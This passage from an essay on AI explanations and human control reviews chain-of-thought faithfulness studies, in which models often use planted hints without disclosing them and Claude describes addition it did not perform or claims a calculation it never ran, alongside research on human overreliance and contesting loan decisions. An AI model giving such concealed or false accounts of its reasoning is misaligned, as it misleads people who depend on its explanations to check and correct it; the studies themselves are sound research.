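- A tag attached to the question lists B as the correct answer.
- The automatic grading system expects B.
- Someone has found out, through unauthorised access to the answer key, that the answer is B.

Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Excluding the reordered options, this happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint; a passing mention did not count. A second procedure searched for telltale keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The table gives the percentage of influenced answers in which each procedure found that the model had disclosed the hint.

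| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
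| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |

Across all the models, the judge found disclosure in 69.7 per cent of cases, and the keyword procedure found it in 82.6 per cent. The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the judge found disclosure in 53.9 per cent of cases and the keyword procedure in 97.3 per cent. A text can contain the word "professor" without disclosing that the professor's opinion was decisive, so the rate depends a good deal on what counts as disclosure.

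Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. By the judge's count, models disclosed the unauthorised answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. This is a problem for everyday use, because a loan officer who asks a language model to assess an application is much more likely to mention a colleague's opinion or last month's assessment than an unauthorised answer key.

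People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a lender copies the final answer into a refusal letter and discards the chain of thought, the applicant will probably never hear about the colleague's opinion.

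It is hard to say whether models' accounts of their reasoning are becoming more reliable. Young tested an older and a newer model from each of two families, and the newer one scored higher both times (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale against DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B against QwQ-32B). The number of parameters a model uses explained little of the variation in scores. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8 per cent in Young's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous, and that the developer may have updated the model in between. If the same model's score can almost double for such reasons, we can't infer a trend by comparing different studies. Young didn't test closed models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic tested, dates from early 2025, so we can't learn much from either experiment about the closed models that companies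 sell now.

### Omission and falsehood

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments treat an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of values, so any account in ordinary sentences must leave most of it out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still describe part of what produced the answer.

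To test this, they applied other measures to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had helped to produce it. In many settings more than a fifth of the texts passed, and for one small Llama model the share reached 60 per cent. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning, and at least half of the texts they could test for that Llama model passed. A Gemma model did comparatively well on the first test and badly on the second, so which model looks more faithful depends on the test.

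They also sampled many answers to each question. When the hint came from a professor, the Gemma model had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was a tag listing the correct answer, extra attempts made little difference for the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that some of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, but they do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. They admit that their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, but the findings from the dots and the unlearning were the same when they used only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

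Leaving something out is different from stating something false, but the distinction doesn't help a person who has to act on the explanation. Suppose a colleague's remark turned the assessment against our applicant, and the explanation discusses only her employment history. She will try to improve her employment history. She gets one letter from the lender, not sixteen, and although the explanation may have helped produce the refusal, it left out the remark, without which the decision would have been different.

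### A sum done one way and described another

Language models can also give accounts of their own reasoning that seem to be false, not just incomplete. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

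Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. The tracing method behind this account captures only a fraction of the calculation and may distort what it captures, so it can't completely rule out that the model does some carrying elsewhere. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and propose that they represent numbers along a kind of spiral and add them by manipulating it. This differs from Anthropic's account, but it doesn't resemble school arithmetic either.

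### When a difference does harm

This would probably not trouble Esposito, since she accepts that an explanation may differ from the model's processes. She is partly right, because nearly every useful explanation differs from the process it explains, if only by being shorter. The difference is harmless if the explanation simplifies how the model works but still correctly predicts what it will do, and harmful if it leads someone to expect behaviour that will not occur. Esposito's statement covers both kinds of difference, but only the harmless kind is compatible with control.

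The explanation that the model carries the 1 is harmless to someone who wants to know whether it can add 47 and 38, because she will presumably get 85 as she expects. But carrying works for numbers of any length, and a model that relies on estimates and last digits might fail on longer ones. The same explanation could do harm if it leads her to conclude that the model can reliably add two twelve-digit numbers.

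Another of Anthropic's examples is more clearly harmful. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of that calculation inside the network. Someone who believed the claim would have no reason to check the answer.

Harm therefore depends on what the recipient wants to do. The lender's advice to save would have been harmless if our applicant had stopped at $2,500, but it misled her when she went on to $4,000. An explanation may also be wrong for almost any purpose, as in a Vienna case where the information supplied contradicted the actual profiling.

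Correct predictions about ordinary cases are not always enough. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in Peters's example, an explanation that cites age will correctly predict many decisions of a model that uses ethnicity, but it would badly mislead a regulator looking for discrimination. To expose the problem, she would have to test the model on people whose age and ethnicity don't follow the usual pattern, or change one of the two in a file and leave the other alone. Zaman and Srivastava similarly point out that an observer may be able to reproduce a model's answer from its chain of thought even though the text never mentions the hint that caused the answer.

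So an explanation may differ from the model's processes as much as Esposito wants, as long as it doesn't mislead recipients about the cases that matter to them. Recipients can't tell whether it misleads them just by reading it, so somebody has to test it.

### Checking without comprehension

The simplest check is to change the file and run the model again. If the lender says in the letter that two fewer inquiries would have got the applicant the loan, the lender can enter two fewer and see whether the model approves it. Nobody has to follow the path through the network, and the applicant can understand the result without any training. A reason such as "insufficient credit experience" can't be tested this way until the lender states how much experience would have been enough. The check also covers only the changes that someone thinks to try, so a tester who never enters a balance above $3,000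 will not find the penalty.

A loan officer can check a language model in a similar way. She deletes her colleague's remark from the request and asks for the assessment again, preferably several times because the answers may vary. If the assessment consistently changes, the remark influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave.

Another check is to compare similar cases. If the lender blames six recent inquiries, then other applicants with six inquiries and otherwise similar files should have fared no better. A regulator with thousands of files can look for exceptions. Yadav and colleagues think this is infeasible for individual customers, who would have to collect many decisions and explanations and bear the whole burden of proof. They also cite research showing that local explanations are hard to audit this way. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove the explanation false,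 because small differences can matter near a threshold, as they did for the people with $2,900 and $3,100.

The applicant can also rely on an independent expert who has access to the model. The expert may only rerun the model on a larger scale, or she may try to trace what happens inside it. Tracing is slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding what its method revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite a study in which even experts put too much faith in explanations that came with no guarantee.

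These checks require access to the real model, which a lender may want to keep secret. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for this situation. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from the model's internal values. The string doesn't reveal those values, but it prevents the lender from later claiming to have committed to different ones.

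When someone applies, the lender sends her the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the model, that the lender computed the explanation from the committed model using the agreed procedure, a version of LIME. LIME needs random numbers to generate its made-up files, so the lender and the applicant each contribute a value so that neither can choose the numbers alone. The applicant's software then checks the proof. In tests with neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

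Proofs are harder to produce for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares systems that prove which model produced an output. One needs about 13 minutes for a single pass of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another reportedly handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model.

A valid proof shows the applicant where the explanation came from, but not that it is faithful, because LIME can run correctly on the right model and still produce a useless approximation. Likewise, a proof that a language model wrote a text would be just as valid if the text were the model's inaccurate story about carrying the 1. Someone still has to rerun the model to check whether the explanation predicts its behavior.

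## What counts as control, and whether explanations give it

Even if someone has rerun the lender's model and confirmed that the explanation in the applicant's letter is true, the explanation gives her no control unless she can use it to change what happens to her. People can feel in control when they are not, so we need a definition of control that an explanation could fail to meet.

### A test of control

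An explanation gives a person control if acting on it changes the outcome, in the direction she intended, more reliably than acting without it. We can write the gain as a difference between two probabilities:

gain = P(intended outcome | she acts on the explanation) − P(intended outcome | she acts without it)

Suppose a lender refuses 200 people. It gives reasons to 100 of them, chosen at random, and no reasons to the rest. All 200 spend six months trying to improve their chances and then apply again. If the lender approves 55 of those who had reasons and 40 of the others, the reasons raised the approval rate by 15 percentage points. The right comparison is with people who tried without an explanation, because anyone can guess that lenders like savings and steady jobs. To count as control, the change must also be one the applicants intended. A letter that discourages people from ever applying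 again changes the outcome, but perhaps only the lender wants that.

Someone who turns a thermostat from 18 to 22 degrees controls the temperature of the room, even if she has no idea how the thermostat works. The numbers on the dial are a simple explanation of its behaviour. Without them she could still find the right setting by trial and error, so they mainly save her time and discomfort. Some people turn the dial to 30 because they expect the room to warm up faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the boiler on and off, so it gives them control over the final temperature but not the speed of heating. They wait just as long and end up too hot.

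A driver who doesn't know how a car works also has control, since the car would have gone left if she had turned the wheel left. Her control has limits that she may not know. On ice, the car may go straight even when she turns the wheel, and a tip to steer gently can improve her chances of turning without teaching her any physics.

If her passenger had a dummy steering wheel and turned it left as the car went round a left-hand bend, he might believe he was driving. His movements would match the car's almost perfectly, but the car would have taken the bend whatever he did. Steering lessons wouldn't help, because his wheel isn't connected to anything. Likewise, even the best explanation gives an applicant no control if the lender never changes a decision. The passenger could still ask the driver to turn, which is roughly what people do when they challenge a decision.

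Esposito is right that people can control things they don't understand, such as a thermostat or a car. But engineers designed those to respond predictably to their users, and credit models are not designed to respond that way to applicants.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins (2019) argues that people who call for explainable AI want a different kind of control, the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. A loan officer can have all these powers and still not know when to use them. If she overrules a fairly accurate model at random, her decisions will get worse. Robbins also asks how someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would know that she had been harmed and should demand an explanation. He concludes that institutions should not use machine learning for decisions that need explaining.

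### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep such control, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, which they also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They first observe that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but he lacks the information and options to influence the attack.

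Their first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief tracks the truth only if the person would have believed something else had the facts been different. Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A credit model can fail in the same way if it responds to something that merely accompanied default in past records.

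The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, or react to her in other ways because of them. For example, if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition and there is a gap in responsibility.

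This requires less than full comprehension. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone to understand a system's capabilities and effects, which she might learn by testing it on huskies in snow, but she need not follow every step from input to output. They accept that systems based on machine learning could in principle satisfy the tracking condition. Other people can then rely on the person who understands the system, much as a pilot relies on engineers and inspectors. On this account, people can also gain control by limiting where a system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a lender could similarly send unusual files to its staff.

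Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions differ from the test above mainly in whose control they concern. A system may track the reasons of its designers, of legislators or of the people who deploy it. A credit model could track the lender's reasons perfectly and have a competent manager responsible for it, while the people it rejects have no influence over it. The conditions can also be met when a system serves bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an indiscriminate weapon as under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. Their conditions help establish whether some human being is properly in charge, but the simpler test is more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether she herself can get a different result.

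### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the title of their well-known cybernetics paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but they proved less than it suggests. The title's claim seems to threaten control without comprehension more directly. If anyone who controls an algorithm must have a model of it, an applicant who merely interprets a letter may be unable to control it.

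In their setting, a system produces events S and a regulator responds with actions R. Together these determine the outcome Z through a fixed rule ψ: R × S → Z. The regulator's behaviour consists of the probabilities p(R|S) with which it chooses each action after each event. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

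The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread.

*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the usual example, a thermostat that measures the temperature outside. Suppose days are cold, mild or warm, and the heater can run on high, on low or not at all. If the thermostat always sets the heater to high on cold days, low on mild days and off on warm days, the room is always at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the room temperature is zero.

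The proof starts with the assumption that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy sometimes gets two different outcomes from the same event. On mild days, for example, it might sometimes run the heater on low and get 20 degrees, and sometimes run it on high and get 25. We could then move a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' overall probabilities more unequal. That would lower the entropy, which is impossible because it was already at its minimum. So all the actions the regulator takes after a given event must lead to the same outcome. It could keep just one of them for each event without doing any worse, and its action would then be a function of the event, h: S → R. This function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

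The theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator. If a house has two identical heaters and the thermostat picks one at random on cold days, the room stays at 20 degrees, but the choice of heater isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby admit this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The theorem also doesn't show what is inside a regulator. As johnswentworth (2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, it shows that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator itself may not work this way, and our thermostat might need only three wires.

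"Good" is also meant narrowly. A regulator is good if it makes outcomes predictable, even if those outcomes are bad. A thermostat that keeps a room at 35 degrees all year meets this standard, because the temperature never varies and so has zero entropy. A reader who commented on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a regulator that does nothing while the streets predictably fill with garbage.

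A newer theorem removes some of these restrictions. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) choose a set of good states, such as all temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within that set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from new sensor input. But these beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and they may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their job with no apparent model of anything.

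None of this requires an applicant to understand the lender's model. Conant and Ashby write that their mapping has essentially the same form as a comparison of "Black Boxes", which ignores internal states. She needs a way to match her actions to the model's behaviour. The theorem does suggest that explanations must differ between people who need different changes to get a loan. If two such people receive the same letter, no rule for acting on it can work for both.

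Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to its cause. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat after its blood has cooled. The cow's skin also senses cold air, so the body can usually respond before the blood cools. An applicant without an explanation can use only the first method. She applies, gets refused, changes something and tries again, and each attempt may take months. With a good explanation, she can deal with the cause before she applies.

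### Empty reasons and settings that do nothing

Explanations can also make people more compliant or more satisfied without giving them any control. In the classic experiment, by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to use it first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a request that gave no reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that 93 per cent agreed when the researcher added the empty reason of having to make copies, and 94 per cent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. With twenty pages, about 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. People may therefore be less swayed by empty reasons when more is at stake.

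Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people to use it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants received no explanations. Ten received empty ones, such as being told to enter her age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten were told that the app used these details to calculate calorie needs, and they saw how certain each recommendation was.

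| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Median trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With ten people in each group, the differences between the two kinds of explanation mean very little. All the participants had a background in IT. But it is striking that eight people felt they understood the algorithm when they had learned nothing about it. There was no algorithm, because the researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so nobody could have gained any control over it. Eiband and colleagues sensibly recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with empty explanations as well as with no explanation.

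Empty explanations do not always reassure people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Fewer people followed the advice when it came with a bogus explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants in an image classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation may have to look reasonable to reassure people.

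Some controls give users no more control than these explanations do. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues let people adjust an experimental version of their social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

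The effect was smaller when some of the same researchers tested it again. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people from a random sample of American households browse a Twitter feed with no setting, a slider that changed how popular the posts were, or a slider that only shuffled them. The shuffling slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Only people who had moved the slider were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the effect came from people's expectations, because the results did not match the predictions of the three other explanations they tested. For example, if people simply valued having a control, those who only saw the slider should have been more satisfied too. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* casts more doubt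 on the idea that people are easily deceived. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

Even a true and nearly complete explanation can have mixed effects on what people think of a program. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a program that estimated the mood of what people wrote. One version also coloured each word to show whether the program rated it positive or negative. The colours made some users think the program was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. Users who already had a theory of how it worked began to notice its mistakes, while those without a theory found the colours helpful. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker report that 100 users expected the version with coloured words to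 perform better, but changed their minds after using it.

These experiments, like a larger body of research, measured trust, satisfaction and perceived accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. We can learn little about control from this correlation, since people may trust a system more because they can now use it well or because a chart impressed them.

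### Whether explanations help operators catch errors

Researchers who want to know whether explanations help a loan officer review a model's recommendations have to count how many right ones she follows and how many wrong ones she overrules, because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the officer follows 80 per cent of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. She follows 64 of the right ones and overrules 4 of the wrong ones, so she makes 68 correct decisions. Now suppose she gets a chart of reasons with each recommendation and, as a result, follows 95 per cent of them. She makes 77 correct decisions, but she is less useful as a check on the model because she catches only one of its 20 errors instead of four. The lender would get 80 correct decisions by using the model without her.

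*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. All participants in an experiment got the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. Those who could see the workings of a model with only a few features were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

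In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, much as Cabitza had warned.

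Professionals, too, seem to be misled by faulty models, even when they are given explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave written cases to 457 hospital clinicians in a randomised study. The clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly by themselves. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. Other advice came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. The highlighted X-rays should have shown the clinicians that something was wrong, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, compared with 11.3 points without them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

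Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI provided explanations did not significantly affect it.

All this may be true of static charts without counting against Esposito, who wants explanation to be a dialogue. Gaole He and colleagues tested a dialogue in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), where 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI. Some could look at explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in conversation. The conversation gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it. But people in both groups relied on the AI too much, and they did so even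 more when a large language model ran the conversation. He and colleagues suspect that explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system.

This study is the closest thing to a direct test of Esposito's proposal, and its results go against the hopeful reading. The participants asked questions, received answers and carried on, so the communication succeeded by her standard, but they did not get better at rejecting bad advice. Still, they had little at stake, because they were deciding about other people's loans in an online study. An applicant seeking her own loan may ask harder questions.

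### Where explanations have improved control

Explanations help in some experiments, usually because they make a wrong answer easier to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's advice. In easy mazes, explanations did not stop people from following wrong advice, since people could already check it easily themselves. In hard mazes, where checking by hand was tedious, an explanation that made checking quicker reduced this overreliance. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and higher rewards also changed how much people relied on the AI.

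A maze is unusual because someone can trace the suggested path and see whether it hits a wall. A loan officer can't check a credit prediction this way, because reading that a borrower is risky due to six recent inquiries doesn't show her whether the borrower will default. Explanations may therefore help operators least with predictions about people, which are the ones that worry Esposito.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A visible contradiction is a useful warning, but a developer could remove it by polishing the text without making the answer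 more accurate.

Part of the problem may be what explanations cover. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) reviewed 222 papers and sorted them by what users were supposed to learn. Research on "explainability" is mostly meant to inform users about a system's outputs and processes. Research on "end-user debugging" is also meant to teach them how to correct the system's errors and how a correction will affect the rest of the system. Users who want control need to know how to make corrections and what those corrections will affect, and they may need to know less about outputs and processes than most explanations tell them.

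All the measured gains described here went to operators or to people using an AI for their own tasks. None of these experiments gave an explanation to someone a model had refused and then recorded the model's next decision after she acted on it. The applicant who saved too much had true advice and still failed, but her case comes from a made-up formula, so we can't use it to estimate how many real applicants would fail the same way.

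Researchers could test part of this cheaply. They could give people a refused application and one of several explanations, ask which changes they would make, and run the model on the changed file. One comparison group would get no explanation and another would get an empty one. The experiment would show whether people choose changes that work, but not whether they could make those changes in real life. A lender could test that by varying its letters at random, as in the example of the 200 applicants, and waiting to see who reapplied.

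## Contesting a decision without understanding the model

Reapplying makes sense only if the lender had good grounds for its first refusal. If it refused our applicant because it had the wrong figure for her debts, or because of her race, she needs it to reverse the refusal and should not have to spend six months saving before she tries again. Esposito says an explanation should let people contest a result, among other things, but an explanation that helps someone plan a new application may not help her dispute the refusal.

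### Recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote contrast justification, which concerns the use of a model as a whole, with recourse and contestability, which concern individual decisions. Recourse is a person's ability to navigate society's rules to achieve her goals. Contestability is the provision of information that she can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They use "revoked" loosely, to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. The information need not be an explanation. If a lender admits that its model was very unsure about an applicant, it has not explained why it refused her, but it has helped her contest the refusal.

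Recourse tells people how to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview can go and find one, but that advice may no longer be true when he applies again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) points out that when many applicants follow such advice, they change the data, and a model refitted to the new data may have a different decision boundary. Contesting a past decision depends on the model that made it, so an employer that retrains its model every month and deletes the old versions destroys much of the evidence.

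Recourse also assumes that the applicant will cooperate, trusting that the decision was sound and that the advice is true of the model. Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks this trust has a downside. She imagines a child-protection agency that uses counterfactuals to tell parents what they must do to get their child back, such as moving house or starting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and they could not ask why moving house mattered. The advice would give them some power over the outcome but also increase the state's power over them.

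Someone who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong. The institution may prefer that she never find out, since it could lose the public's trust or face a claim for damages. She also has to find the error herself. Justification, by contrast, requires the developers and the institution to show that the model is reliable.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and require only the first. The applicant has to show a serious possibility of error, but she does not have to prove one. This follows from their broad definition of contesting, which includes demanding a review. It also seems fair, because the lender has the model and the records while she has only a letter. But the review will be worth little if the lender just runs the same file through the same model.

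To keep things simple, Huang and Grote assume that the model makes the decision alone. If a loan officer decides with the model's advice, the applicant also has to find out how the officer used the score, because the officer may have misused a good prediction or corrected for a bad one.

### Kyle Behm and the personality tests

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but nobody had complained about his behaviour in the jobs he had held since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination,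 arguing that the companies discriminated by using the tests. *The Right to Explanation* (2022), by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, gives this account, but Huang and Grote describe the case as a lawsuit.

Discrimination is the first of the three kinds of failure that Huang and Grote examine. Behm needed to know whether he would have got an interview with a better test result. If not, the tests had not kept him from getting the jobs and he had no case. If so, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score but had little to do with how well he could do the work. A counterfactual explanation could have supplied the first fact but neither of the others. His record in earlier jobs helped establish the last. Another candidate with the same score, diagnosis and counterfactual could not make Behm's argument if his illness had damaged his work record.

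Race is a simpler case. If an employer's model would have given a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, with everything else in his file unchanged, he can see what is wrong without an expert. Huang and Grote think he can demand a review on this basis alone, even if the model treats racial groups equally on average.

However, a counterfactual test can only change information that is in the file. If the employer never recorded race, nobody can run the test for race, although the model may still be responding to it through ZIP codes in a segregated city. The applicant could ask what would have happened with a different ZIP code, but then, like Behm, he would have to show what the ZIP code stands for.

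### A pattern that does not fit the person

Huang and Grote's second case is a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from people's habits and basic health history. It rates a man called Yaojun as high-risk, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can lead to anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron.

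If the model is right about 95 per cent of people, Yaojun has to argue that he is probably one of the other 5 per cent, not that the model is bad. He needs to know which pattern led to his prediction and why it does not apply to him. The counterfactual gives him the pattern if it happens to mention his diet. To explain why the pattern does not apply, he has to know about iron in vegan food, the link between iron and anaemia, the symptoms of anaemia, and thalassaemia. Huang and Grote call this "a tall ask".

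Even then, he would have shown only that the model's prediction had a poor basis. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction could be right by accident. His argument is enough to trigger a review, in which a doctor could settle the matter, but not to overturn the result.

Some failures are both individual and general. In 2020 the British authorities set pupils' exam grades with an algorithm that relied on their schools' past results. Huang and Grote treat this as a failure of justification, since the choice of predictor affected everybody. But an excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could also say, like Yaojun, that the pattern did not fit her. The public may discover through complaints like hers that a model should not be in use at all.

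### Errors in the record and in the calculation

In the third case, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because it calculates that her debt payments are too high a share of her income. The calculation is wrong because of a clerical error, an outdated record or an incorrect formula. Suppose her debt payments are $1,800 a month, or 30 per cent of her $6,000 monthly income. The bank still counts a $900 monthly car payment that ended last year, so it calculates 45 per cent.

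If the bank writes that it would have approved her with a ratio below 40 per cent, she can calculate her ratio and see that something is wrong. If it writes that a larger deposit would have been enough, she may start saving for one. Both statements are true of the model, but only the first helps her find the mistake. Since such mistakes are more or less random, no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably reveal them.

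Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show Aisha her record, ask her whether it is correct, and run the application again if it is not. This takes less work than searching for a revealing counterfactual and finds more errors. It would still miss an incorrect formula if the bank showed her only the raw figures, because those figures could all be correct, so the bank should also show her the ratio it calculated from them.

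### Why advice rarely doubles as evidence

An applicant who wants a better result next time needs to hear about features she can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to hear about race, sex or age, which she can't easily change and which the employer should not have considered. Huang and Grote therefore expect the two sets of features to overlap little, so that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes. Designers of recourse programs deliberately leave out race because advice to change it would be useless. The better such a program is at giving practical advice, the less it will reveal about discrimination. Errors are an exception. For example, the bank got Aisha's debt ratio wrong, but the ratio is also something she could lower.

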